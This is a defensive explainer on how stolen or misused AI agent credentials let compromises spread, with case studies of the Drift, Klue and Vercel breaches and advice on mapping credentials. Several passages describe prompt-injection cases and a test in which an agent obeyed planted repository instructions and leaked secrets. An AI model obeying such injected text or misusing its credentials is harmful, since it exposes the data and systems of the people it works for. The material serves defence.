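# Stolen AI agent credentials: how compromise spreads through connected tools, and how to limit it

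## What credentials an AI agent holds and how they are misused

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as looking up a customer, sending a message or restarting a server. The systems it acts on are usually outside the agent, and they accept a request only with a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves the sender has the right to make it. An agent that works across many systems holds many credentials, so an attacker who steals one or gains influence over the agent can act inside those systems with the agent's rights. Ordinary software had this problem long before language models, and much of the vocabulary dates from then.

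A connector (a plugin, integration or tool server) links the agent to an outside system. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. South (2025) judged it the most widely adopted in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation. Under MCP, the agent's application is a client that connects to MCP servers, each of which offers data for the model to read and tools for it to call. This often requires two credentials, one for the client to use the MCP server and another for the server to log in to the service behind it, such as Salesforce or GitHub. MCP's initial design had no authentication, and when South wrote, developers were still handling the server's login to the service in their own ways. The number of tools still grew quickly. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization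 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

As a running example, take a customer-support agent at a company that sells online software. A customer writes that the service has become slow. The agent finds the customer's contract, checks server load, adds capacity and tells the engineer on duty. It needs six systems to do this.

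| System | What it does | Credential the agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| Customer relationship management (CRM) | Keeps each customer's contacts, contracts and sales history | OAuth tokens |
| Ticketing | Records customers' requests, the replies and any attached files | OAuth tokens |
| Messaging | Carries chat among staff | OAuth tokens |
| Monitoring (observability) | Collects logs and measurements from running software and raises alarms | API key |
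| Provisioning | Opens customer accounts and switches on the features a customer has bought | API key |
| Cloud control plane | Creates, changes and deletes the company's servers, storage, networks and permissions | Service account |

### Keys, service accounts and tokens

An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a program, which sends it with every request. It typically works until someone deletes it or it expires. It is also a bearer secret, so anyone who holds it can use it from any machine without further proof. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens (keys that users create for their own accounts), and only 8.5% used OAuth. A survey of public code on GitHub, also cited by Ganesan, found 24,008 leaked secrets in MCP configuration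 files, of which 2,117 were valid.

A service account is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. In Google's version, the program signs a request with its private key and receives an access token. No user consents, because the program acts on its own behalf. Google Cloud recommends that programs obtain short-lived tokens, which expire after an hour by default, instead of keeping a service account key. This choice matters a good deal for the support agent because its service account credential gives access to the cloud control plane.

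OAuth covers the remaining case, in which a program acts on an account that belongs to someone else. Before OAuth, users gave the program their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this: the program had to store the password, typically in clear text; it got far more access than it needed; and the user could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth replaces the password with tokens that carry limited permissions. When an administrator connects the support agent to the CRM, the grant usually works as follows.

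1. The agent's application sends the administrator's browser to the CRM's authorization server, along with the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading contacts.
2. The administrator logs in there, with password and second factor, and consents to the scopes. The application never sees the password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the application with a temporary code.
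4. The application sends that code to the authorization server, together with a secret of its own, and receives an access token and, in most long-running uses, a refresh token.
5. The agent attaches the access token to each request. The CRM checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and answers.
6. When the access token expires, the application presents the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. No person takes part.
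7. To end the arrangement, the user or an administrator revokes the grant, and the authorization server refuses the refresh token from then on. An access token already in circulation may go on working until it expires, if the CRM does not check back with the authorization server.

### Why a new password may not lock the thief out

The password and second factor are used only in step 2. Every later step relies on tokens, so a thief with a working token doesn't need to log in. *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' methods, warns that access through a token bypasses the second factor and may continue after a password change. Refresh tokens are more useful to a thief than access tokens. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues write in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, the 2025 update to OAuth's security advice, that a refresh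 token represents the full scope of access granted to a client, whereas an access token may carry only part of it and soon expires.

Whether a password change ends a refresh token depends on the provider. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise only that authorization servers "MAY" revoke refresh tokens when a password changes. Microsoft's rule depends on the type of application. Tokens issued to a confidential client, meaning an application on a server that can keep a secret of its own, remain valid when the user changes or resets the password. They also survive an administrator's reset through the Azure portal, but not a reset through two other Microsoft administration sites. A hosted support agent would normally be a confidential client. Its refresh tokens last 90 days by default, and each use yields a new one without cancelling the old, so the thief's copy and the agent's can both keep working.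 Explicitly revoking all of the user's refresh tokens does end them. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* describes a stricter rule for applications that read a user's mail. A new password cancels both their access and refresh tokens, except for programs built on Google's own Apps Script.

The one real obstacle for a thief is that a confidential client's refresh token works only with the client's own secret. Hardt notes that an operator can disable a whole set of stolen refresh tokens at once by changing that secret. But an intruder who has broken into the server that stores the tokens will often find the secret there too.

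Resetting a password does not help with stolen API keys or service accounts, because they have no user password to change. Deleting a stolen key may not end the thief's access either. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a thief with a user's Amazon cloud keys may be able to open a separate session with the same permissions, and that session can persist after the company deactivates the original keys.

### Three kinds of compromise

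The smallest case is the theft of one token. Suppose the support agent's monitoring key ends up in a log file and an outsider copies it. The outsider can then query the monitoring system from anywhere. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification warns that requests made with stolen tokens look legitimate to the service that receives them. The initial damage is limited to what the key permits, and revoking the key stops its further use. But one token can still do a lot of damage. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026 stole developers' tokens for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and used them to publish copies of itself inside packages that the victims maintained. Ganesan traces this to long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine.

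Theft of a whole token store, where an agent, a company or a connector vendor keeps its tokens, is worse. An intruder who copies the support agent's store gets access to all six systems at once. If the store belongs to a vendor that serves many companies, the intruder has a way into each of them, as happened in 2025 with Drift, a sales chatbot. A developer's laptop can also become a token store unintentionally. In the "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, malicious versions of the Nx build tool collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and ran AI command-line tools already installed there to help find them. To recover from such a theft, the owner needs a list of everything that was in the store, and many owners don't have one.

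In the remaining case, the attacker gets the agent to misuse its own valid credentials without stealing them. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in text the agent will read. For example, a customer could open a ticket that tells the support agent to attach another company's contract to its reply. If the agent complies, the CRM receives a request from the usual client with the usual token. Ganesan summarises a similar 2025 incident involving GitHub's MCP connector. A malicious issue (a bug report or comment) in a public repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent could do this because one broad token covered every repository the user could reach. Replacing the token would not have helped, because the agent would have misused the new one in the same way.

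Attackers can also steal credentials by manipulating an agent. In 2026 attackers hijacked several coding agents with a crafted pull-request title, and the agents leaked the secrets stored in their working environment. After such a leak, the defender has to deal with a stolen credential as well as a misled agent.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held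 the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

The obvious repairs would not have worked. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission from the staff. The compiler had no way to specify which one it meant to use for a given file. His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access to the object named in it. With capabilities,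 the user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file along with the request, so a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

The support agent is in roughly the same position as the compiler, because its CRM token opens every customer's account while each customer has a right to only one. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content acts with the authority of the person who set the task. The comparison fits the agent's authority better than its confusion. The compiler's code kept the file name separate from the program's own instructions, but a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and may mistake one for the other. Capabilities would limit what a misled agent can access without making it harder to mislead.

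An agent's credentials can also be misused without prompt injection. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company assistant that runs on enterprise-wide credentials. An employee who cannot open a repository directly can ask the assistant to fetch its contents.

### Why agents make an old problem worse

A conventional integration, such as one that copies new tickets into a CRM, repeats a few calls that its programmers fixed in advance, whereas an agent chooses its calls as it works. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, notes that agents' tasks may span several systems, run for extended periods and require further privileges along the way. The July 2026 version of the protocol therefore specifies how clients can request refresh tokens. It is becoming normal for agents to hold these tokens, which are longer-lived and more valuable than access tokens.

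The agent also reads text from strangers as part of its job. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which the agent has permission to open and anyone can send messages to. The support agent's ticketing system works the same way, as does any CRM field that a customer can fill in through a web form.

An agent's credentials can also reach the programs it starts. The tests and scripts that a coding agent runs commonly inherit the environment variables of the process that launched them, and many operators put API keys in those variables. Ganesan stresses that the agent's own safeguards do not observe what these programs do. Agents also act faster than people do, without a person checking each step, so they can complete a mistaken or malicious chain of actions before anyone looks.

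Goel tested several of these weaknesses with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using ten runs per scenario and at first no defences. In 40% of runs, the agent used a command shell where reading and writing files would have been enough. It followed instructions planted in repository files in 90% of runs. In the two scenarios where it ran untrusted commands or scripts, secrets were exposed every time. Ten runs per scenario with a year-old model are weak evidence of how often deployed agents fail today. The results from the last two scenarios may hold for longer than the others, though, because once a hostile script is running with the keys in its environment, the model's judgement can no longer stop it.

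### Least privilege and reach

The standard answer to excess authority is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Jerome Saltzer stated the core of the rule in 1974 (quoted in course slides by Seamons, 2017), and his 1975 paper with Schroeder included it among eight design principles. Lodderstedt and colleagues apply it to OAuth, where an access token should carry the minimum privileges for its use and work at only one service or, failing that, a small set of them. For the support agent, this would mean a CRM token that can read contacts and contracts but not export the whole customer list, and a cloud credential that can add capacity to one group of servers but not create new users.

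Applying least privilege means judging each credential by its permissions. A credential's reach is every system that someone can enter with it, directly or through other credentials found along the way, and it can be much larger than those permissions suggest. In the simplest case, described in MITRE ATT&CK, a thief with a token for a person's main email account can get into the person's other accounts by requesting password resets and reading the replies. In the running example, a token that only reads tickets looks harmless on a list of permissions, but if an engineer once pasted a cloud key into a ticket, the token's reach includes the cloud control plane.

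## How past compromises spread from one token to many systems

In August 2025 an intruder used tokens stolen from Salesloft, the vendor of the Drift chatbot, to search the customer records of hundreds of companies for credentials pasted into support tickets. In 2026 intruders also broke into the market intelligence company Klue and the AI company Context.ai, took tokens these suppliers held for their users, and used them to enter other companies' systems. Some victims had logs detailed enough to date the intruder's actions to the second, but the suppliers have published much less about how they lost the tokens.

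### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and collect sales leads. It connected to each company's Salesforce account and, if the company chose, to services such as Slack and Google Workspace. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and obtained the tokens for customers' integrations.

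Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate. Mandiant dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. It found that the intruder had used Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub to explore and list secrets. The intruder had also copied code and the secrets held in environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts.

How the intruder got from GitHub into AWS is not public. A cloud key among the copied secrets would explain it, and Mandiant's repairs included replacing secrets found in code, but Salesloft does not confirm this in its notices. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, says a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift, but does not identify that token. How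 the intruder got into GitHub is also unexplained. CyberScoop pointed this out in September 2025, and Mandiant's final summary does not explain it.

After months inside the vendor, the intruder stole data from the vendor's customers over about ten days. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers". The two statements may refer to different things, since every company with a token in Drift was potentially affected, and neither Google nor Salesforce gave a count of confirmed thefts.

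The intruder used a Python program to automate the theft from each company. The queries that Larsen and colleagues published first count the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then fetch details of recently active users and up to 10,000 cases at a time. After copying the data to their own servers, the intruder searched it for secrets such as AWS access keys, passwords, credentials for virtual private networks and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud service that stores large business databases. Long-term AWS keys are easy to find in a mass of text because their identifiers all begin with the same four letters. Larsen and colleagues judged that harvesting credentials was the main purpose of the campaign.

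Cloudflare, a website security and delivery company, was one of the victims and published a detailed record of what the intruder did in its systems (Cloudflare, 2025). The company handled support cases in Salesforce and used Drift to let website visitors contact it.

| Time in August 2025 (UTC) | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 9 August, 11:51 | Tested a Cloudflare API token that had been issued to a Cloudflare customer, and found it invalid |
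| 12 August, 22:14 | Entered Cloudflare's area of Salesforce with the stolen Drift credential and listed the types of record in it |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Read the structure of the support-case records and ran a first broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, checked that this was the live system and looked up the limits on automated requests |
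| 16 August, 19:26 | Returned after about two days and counted the cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | Logged in from a new address and copied the text of the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job to hide the copying |

The copying took just over three minutes and needed no special tool, since bulk export is an ordinary Salesforce function. The attacker had spent the preceding days learning what the records contained and how much data Salesforce would return at once. The attacker then deleted the export job, which removed the main trace, but Cloudflare reconstructed the sequence from other logs.

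The intruder took the text of the support cases but not the attached files. Cloudflare does not ask customers to send secrets, but they sometimes paste logs or keys into their requests for help. When Cloudflare searched the same text, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. The intruder had therefore moved from a website chatbot to a security company's support records, and may have obtained keys to its customers' accounts. There is no evidence that the intruder used such keys to get into those accounts.

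Cloudflare's finding covers only part of the risk. The company can watch for misuse of tokens it issued, but if the same ticket contained an AWS key, Cloudflare would not see anyone use that key at Amazon. Mandiant told CyberScoop that it had seen no further use of the stolen credentials, but that statement dates from August 2025 and refers only to the investigations then under way. The failed test on 9 August suggests that the intruder did try out keys. Cloudflare does not know where the token used in that test came from, but says it could have come from another Drift customer.

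Customers could connect Drift to their email as well as to Salesforce. On 9 August, the intruder used tokens from the Drift Email integration to read mail in what Google called "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not to others at the same company. Elastic (2025), a search software company, found that one of its email accounts had been exposed this way, while its Salesforce records were unaffected.

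Salesloft initially told customers that the incident affected only those with the Salesforce integration. Google's discovery of the email thefts disproved this on 28 August, and Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. After an intruder has accessed a token store, it is safer to judge the damage by all the tokens it held than by the misuse found so far.

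The Drift compromise was one of a series of attacks. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) dates the start of the series to mid-2025, when callers posing as IT support talked employees into authorising an application that looked like Salesforce's own data-loading tool, so the victims themselves issued the tokens. After Drift, attackers targeted customers of Gainsight, another vendor of software that connects to Salesforce, in November 2025, and Klue in June 2026. Microsoft found that the intruders' requests often looked the same as legitimate ones.

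### Klue, June 2026

Klue collects information about its clients' competitors. Its Battlecards product gives salespeople short briefings on rival products and connects to the client's CRM. According to Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026), hundreds of large organisations sync data with Klue in this way.

Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) contains the most authoritative account of how the break-in at Klue began. Klue gave CrowdStrike, a security company, access to its systems, backups and logs, and CrowdStrike finished its investigation on 30 June. It found that on 11 June an intruder had used a GitHub personal access token, stolen earlier, to add code to the service that runs Klue's integrations. The code collected the credentials that passed through that service, including access and refresh tokens for clients' Salesforce accounts.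 CrowdStrike could not establish how the intruder had obtained the GitHub token.

Earlier reports describe the first credential differently. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), written for the US brokerage firms that FINRA oversees, calls it a service-account credential. Huntress (2026), a security company and one of the victims, reports that Klue created it to test an integration, later abandoned the project and left the credential active. BetaKit traces it to a limited pilot in 2022. These accounts would be consistent if the GitHub token belonged to a service account set up for that pilot. If that inference is right, a credential left over from an abandoned pilot gave access to the live connections of Klue's clients.

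The method also differed from the Drift theft. As far as CrowdStrike's summary shows, the Klue intruder changed a running program so that it handed over tokens, instead of copying them from storage. Encrypting the stored tokens would probably not have prevented this, because the integration service needs a usable token whenever it calls a client's CRM.

The tokens were in use within hours. Datadog saw the earliest activity at 12:56 UTC on 11 June. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports that the security company ReliaQuest counted nearly 1,000 queries in one 15-minute burst and found stretches of copying that lasted more than six hours, all within roughly a day. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so the intruder's scripts had to request the data in batches. They requested as much as possible, and some requests failed because the table was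 too large or the connected account had no permission to read it. In some affected environments, the intruder also used refresh tokens to keep access.

FINRA says that Klue detected the breach on 12 June, but Klue's later summary says that Salesforce warned Klue that morning about suspicious traffic from Klue's integration service. Klue then shut down the affected parts of the service, disabled the compromised GitHub tokens and replaced its OAuth credentials.

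Klue also disabled its integrations with HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Gong, Chorus, Clari, Google Drive and Slack. The confirmed losses involve far fewer systems. Some affected companies told Klue that the intruder had taken data from Salesforce and from Gong, which records and analyses sales calls. At Huntress, the intruder took sales contacts, price quotes, subscription details and salespeople's notes from Salesforce, but only information about Huntress's own employees from Gong. Huntress found no effect on its products, its infrastructure or its customers' credentials.

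When the thieves published the Huntress files on 22 June, some file names suggested more sensitive data than the files contained. One file was named after the payment company Stripe, but Huntress had installed the Stripe integration without ever using it, and the file held little more than creation and modification dates. Huntress concluded that the thieves had exported everything they could read, regardless of its value.

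More than a dozen organisations, many of them security companies, have confirmed that the breach affected them. FINRA's list includes LastPass, Snyk, Tanium, BeyondTrust and Recorded Future. Recorded Future reported losing client names and email addresses, and possibly some contract information. Tanium said it had found no evidence of access to support information or passwords, but that the intruder may have read sales records and contact details. Beazley Security Labs' *Supply Chain Attack of Klue Market Intelligence Platform* (2026) noted on 22 June that there were no public reports of the intruder moving from the Salesforce accounts into other systems. The Gong data is consistent with this, because Klue held separate tokens for Gong that the intruder could use without going through Salesforce.

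Sources disagree about who carried out the attack. FINRA names Icarus, an extortion group that appeared in April 2026. Beazley Security Labs reports that ReliaQuest tentatively identified ShinyHunters, a better-known group, and that ShinyHunters claimed the attack on Telegram on 21 June. According to CRN, ReliaQuest named no one in the same report and only noted that others had blamed ShinyHunters for similar attacks. Microsoft uses its own label, Storm-3138, and places the attack among campaigns whose methods resemble those of ShinyHunters.

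The best evidence comes from Huntress and points to Icarus. The extortion emails sent to Huntress staff on 16 June gave a contact address on Session, a messaging service, and the same address appeared on Icarus's website. The sender wrote again 38 minutes later to correct the address, and the website later changed to match. On 22 June Icarus published files that Huntress recognised as its own. Icarus therefore had the data and ran the extortion. It is less certain that the same people planted the code at Klue, because criminals also sell and share what they steal. On 24 June another party claimed to have data from the incident and threatened to release information about nearly 200 companies. Huntress could not verify the claim.

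### Context.ai and Vercel, disclosed in April 2026

The third chain started with Context.ai's AI Office Suite, a workspace released in June 2025 where individual users worked with AI agents on presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications, which required OAuth tokens. At least one user worked at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer.

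1. In about February 2026, malware called Lumma Stealer infected the computer of a Context.ai employee and copied work credentials and tokens. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) treats the infection as confirmed, citing the security firm Hudson Rock and CyberScoop among others. Context.ai does not mention malware in its own statement.
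2. In March, an intruder entered Context.ai's AWS environment. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company detected this, stopped it and later closed the environment. Only in April, with information from Vercel, did it learn that the intruder had also "likely" taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users.
3. One of these tokens came from the Vercel employee, who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings had apparently let an employee grant such broad access to a company account. Vercel (2026) confirms in its security bulletin that the intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account by way of Context.ai.
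4. The Workspace account led to the employee's account at Vercel, and from there the intruder moved into an internal Vercel environment.
5. Inside, the intruder listed and decrypted environment variables that belonged to Vercel's customers.

Vercel has not disclosed how the intruder moved into the internal environment in step 4. Trend Micro mentions several possibilities, including single sign-on (one login that opens many company systems), credentials found in the employee's email or files, and another internal tool connected through OAuth. Each would call for a different defence. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026 without adding this detail to its bulletin, so it is unclear from this case which defence would have stopped the intruder at that step.

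The environment variables made the intrusion dangerous for other companies. A program hosted at Vercel often needs keys for a database, a payment service or an AI model, and developers store these keys as variables in their Vercel project. Developers could mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody could read its value back, but at the time of the breach they had to do this for each variable, and unmarked variables stayed readable even if they contained keys. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects might have 500 to 1,500. Not every variable holds a secret, and the intruder reached only a limited group of customers, but each exposed key could open a system outside Vercel.

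The unmarked variables were encrypted, according to Vercel's bulletin, which describes the intruder as decrypting them and is the better source on this point. Trend Micro writes that they were not encrypted at rest (while stored on disk), but also quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that Vercel encrypts all customers' variables. The answer makes little practical difference. Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals the disk or a copy of the stored data, but this intruder was working through Vercel's own systems, which had to be able to decrypt the unmarked variables to display them.

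Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a small number of further accounts. It also found a few compromised customer accounts that appeared unrelated to the April incident. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security firm Socket to check the software packages it publishes for other developers, and found no tampering. Because Vercel maintains Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites, malicious code in one of its packages could have reached far more companies than the stolen variables did.

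One indication that someone obtained a stolen key comes from a Vercel customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, who said publicly that OpenAI had sent a warning on 10 April about a leaked API key. Zagoruiko said the key had never existed anywhere except at Vercel. OpenAI typically sends such warnings when a key appears publicly. Vercel announced the breach nine days later. If this single account is accurate, at least one credential had left Vercel before customers knew to replace theirs, though the account does not show that anyone used the key.

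Other claims about the incident are less well supported. Someone claiming to belong to ShinyHunters offered Vercel data for sale on a criminal forum, but known members of the group denied involvement. Trend Micro initially dated the original compromise to June 2024 and overstated how many customers' secrets were exposed. It corrected both points on 21 April.

### Intrusions run by AI agents

In all three cases the credentials came from a supplier of connected software, and in two the software involved AI agents. By late 2026 attackers were also using their own agents to find and exploit credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who searched GitHub for OAuth application secrets using ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents carry out attacks.

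An application secret is the OAuth client's own credential, unlike the user tokens stolen at Drift and Klue. Microsoft explains that a thief can use it to take control of the application and then act as the application inside the organisation's tenant, its own area of a cloud service. The attackers' agents did this in the compromised organisations and took various further actions there. Such an attack can begin with a secret that a developer has published by mistake, without the attacker first breaking into a vendor. Ganesan reports thousands of leaked secrets in MCP configuration files, which suggests that attackers who search for published secrets might find many.

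Three weeks later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused the framework: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups it links to China and "Sleet" for those it links to North Korea. The groups used ARTEX to scan networks, attack credentials and exploit web applications. Microsoft says this accelerated work they were already doing.

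Every step in the Drift, Klue and Vercel chains was possible without an AI agent, but some took time. At Cloudflare, the intruder spent days learning how the company organised its support cases, with long pauses between queries. An agent that can read the structure of an unfamiliar system and choose its own next query could learn this faster, and at many companies at once. Defenders would then have less time between the first odd request and the loss of the data.

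It is hard to tell from speed alone whether an intruder used an AI agent. Rauch said he strongly suspected that the Vercel intruder was "significantly accelerated by AI", citing the pace of the attack and the intruder's knowledge of Vercel. Trend Micro took the suggestion seriously but noted that ordinary scripts could account for some of the speed. The Klue thefts support that caution, since simple Python scripts appear to have made nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes. Vercel's bulletin calls the intruder highly sophisticated and does not mention AI. The ARTEX cases are better evidence of intrusions run by agents, because Microsoft identified the tool.

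### Where the spread stopped

The Drift, Klue and Vercel intrusions all spread beyond the first credential, but none is known to have kept spreading indefinitely. The table lists the two routes out of Drift separately because they ended in different places.

| Incident | First credential | Onward step | Systems reached | Where the known spread stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, Salesforce route | Salesloft's GitHub tokens, origin unknown | Into Drift's AWS environment by an undisclosed step, then out with customers' tokens | Salesforce records at hundreds of companies | In the records. Cloudflare saw no misuse of the 104 tokens found in its own |
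| Drift, email route | The same | Customers' tokens for Drift Email | A very small number of Google Workspace accounts | At the accounts that users had connected to Drift |
| Klue | A GitHub token, origin unknown | Code added to the integration service, which collected clients' tokens | Clients' Salesforce accounts and, at some companies, Gong | In CRM data at most of the victims that gave details |
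| Context.ai and Vercel | A Context.ai employee's credentials, reportedly taken by malware | A Vercel employee's token, then internal systems by an undisclosed step | Customers' environment variables | At the variables, apart from one reported leak of a key |

The Klue breach is the clearest evidence that a compromise does not always keep spreading. The intruder had working tokens for many companies and copied whatever the tokens gave access to, yet most of the victims that described their losses reported the theft of CRM data only. HackerOne's *Security Advisory* gives one reason. HackerOne runs programmes in which outside researchers report security flaws to companies, so it holds reports of flaws that its customers may not yet have fixed. Its rules keep these reports out of the CRM. The intruder copied business contacts and sales records, but HackerOne's preliminary investigation found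 no sign of access to the flaw reports.

Such a rule works best for information that a company's own staff enter. Cloudflare had never asked for keys in support cases, but customers sent them anyway.

The permissions on the stolen tokens also limited what the thieves could reach. A Drift Email token opened one person's mailbox, not the whole company's mail. At Klue's clients, some queries failed because the connected account didn't have permission to read the table. By contrast, the Vercel employee's "Allow All" grant gave a document-writing tool broad access to a work account, and the thief inherited that access. Revoking tokens helped too. Google reported that the Drift attacks on Salesforce ended when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, although by then the intruder had held Cloudflare's case text for three days.

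These endpoints are only the last places where someone saw the intruder. Companies usually publish statements within days or weeks, when they know little about any systems but their own. If a thief later uses an AWS key from a stolen support ticket, the evidence will appear in the logs of the company that owns the key, and that company may have no reason to connect it with a chatbot on a supplier's website.

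## Map what each credential can reach

Any organisation that runs agents should know which accounts and keys belong to programs, who owns them, and what they can access, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, an annual report from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. A list is enough to show who owns a key, but tracing what the key can access requires a graph, because the systems it opens may contain further keys.

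### Making the inventory

A company can build the list in six steps.

1. List the agents. Include those the company wrote, those inside products it buys, such as Drift, and those that run on employees' own machines.
2. List each agent's connectors. An MCP server that logs in to a service behind it may need two entries.
3. Export each connected service's own list of OAuth grants, API keys, personal access tokens and service accounts, and compare it with the list from step 2. A grant that matches no known agent is either a leftover or something an employee connected.
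4. Record each credential's owner, scopes, expiry date and last use. The owner should be a person who still works there and can say whether the agent needs the credential.
5. Find every token store and every stray copy: secrets managers, configuration files, environment variables, build servers, laptops and vendors.
6. Search the text inside each connected system for credentials that people have left there.

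Software can do part of step 2. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a tool that reads an agent program's source code and lists the prompts, models, tools, memory and other agents attached to each agent. The tool needs that code, which a company rarely has for agents it buys.

Step 3 is the best chance of finding tools that employees connected themselves. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) lists the usual routes. An employee can click "Allow" on an OAuth consent screen, link an account to an assistant that works by text message, save a password in the agent's browser, create an API key for the agent, or install it on a work laptop. The article promotes one way of managing such agents, but the routes it lists are ordinary product features. An OAuth grant normally appears in the service's list of connected applications, so reviewing that list would probably have revealed the Vercel employee's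 grant to Context.ai. A saved password leaves almost no trace, because the agent's login looks like the employee's own. An agent on a laptop can use whatever the laptop can, so its inventory entry has to cover the files and logged-in accounts on that machine.

### What inventories of MCP servers have found

Ganesan cites three figures on MCP credentials from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study of 5,205 GitHub repositories by the security company Astrix: 88% of servers need credentials, 53% use static keys and 8.5% use OAuth. The study also found that 79% of servers that used API keys took them from environment variables.

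These percentages are less reliable than they look. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, so the findings cover fewer than 4,000. GitHub's search returns only the first 1,000 results per query, and Skverer sorted by popularity, which favoured well-known projects. A language model then classified each server from its README file, without checking the code. The 88% consists of the 53%, the 8.5% and a further 26.4% of servers for which the model recorded a credential of unknown type. Among servers whose credential type it could identify, about 86% used static keys. The study supports the conclusion that static keys were far more common than OAuth in popular open-source servers in 2025, but it does not show how many companies ran those servers or which keys they used.

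For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found candidate servers through search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each an MCP handshake, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used static tokens or keys. Zhou and colleagues measured how clients authenticate to servers, whereas Skverer mainly counted how servers authenticate to the services behind them, so the higher share of OAuth is not evidence of progress since Skverer's study. A server can require OAuth from its clients and still keep a static database password, or it can hold a powerful key and let clients connect without authentication.

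Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal CRM server, put online without authentication. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records of customers' names, addresses and phone numbers without a stolen credential. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, though some of these were protected by static tokens. More worrying, it counted 687 tools for running operating-system commands that servers offered without authentication.

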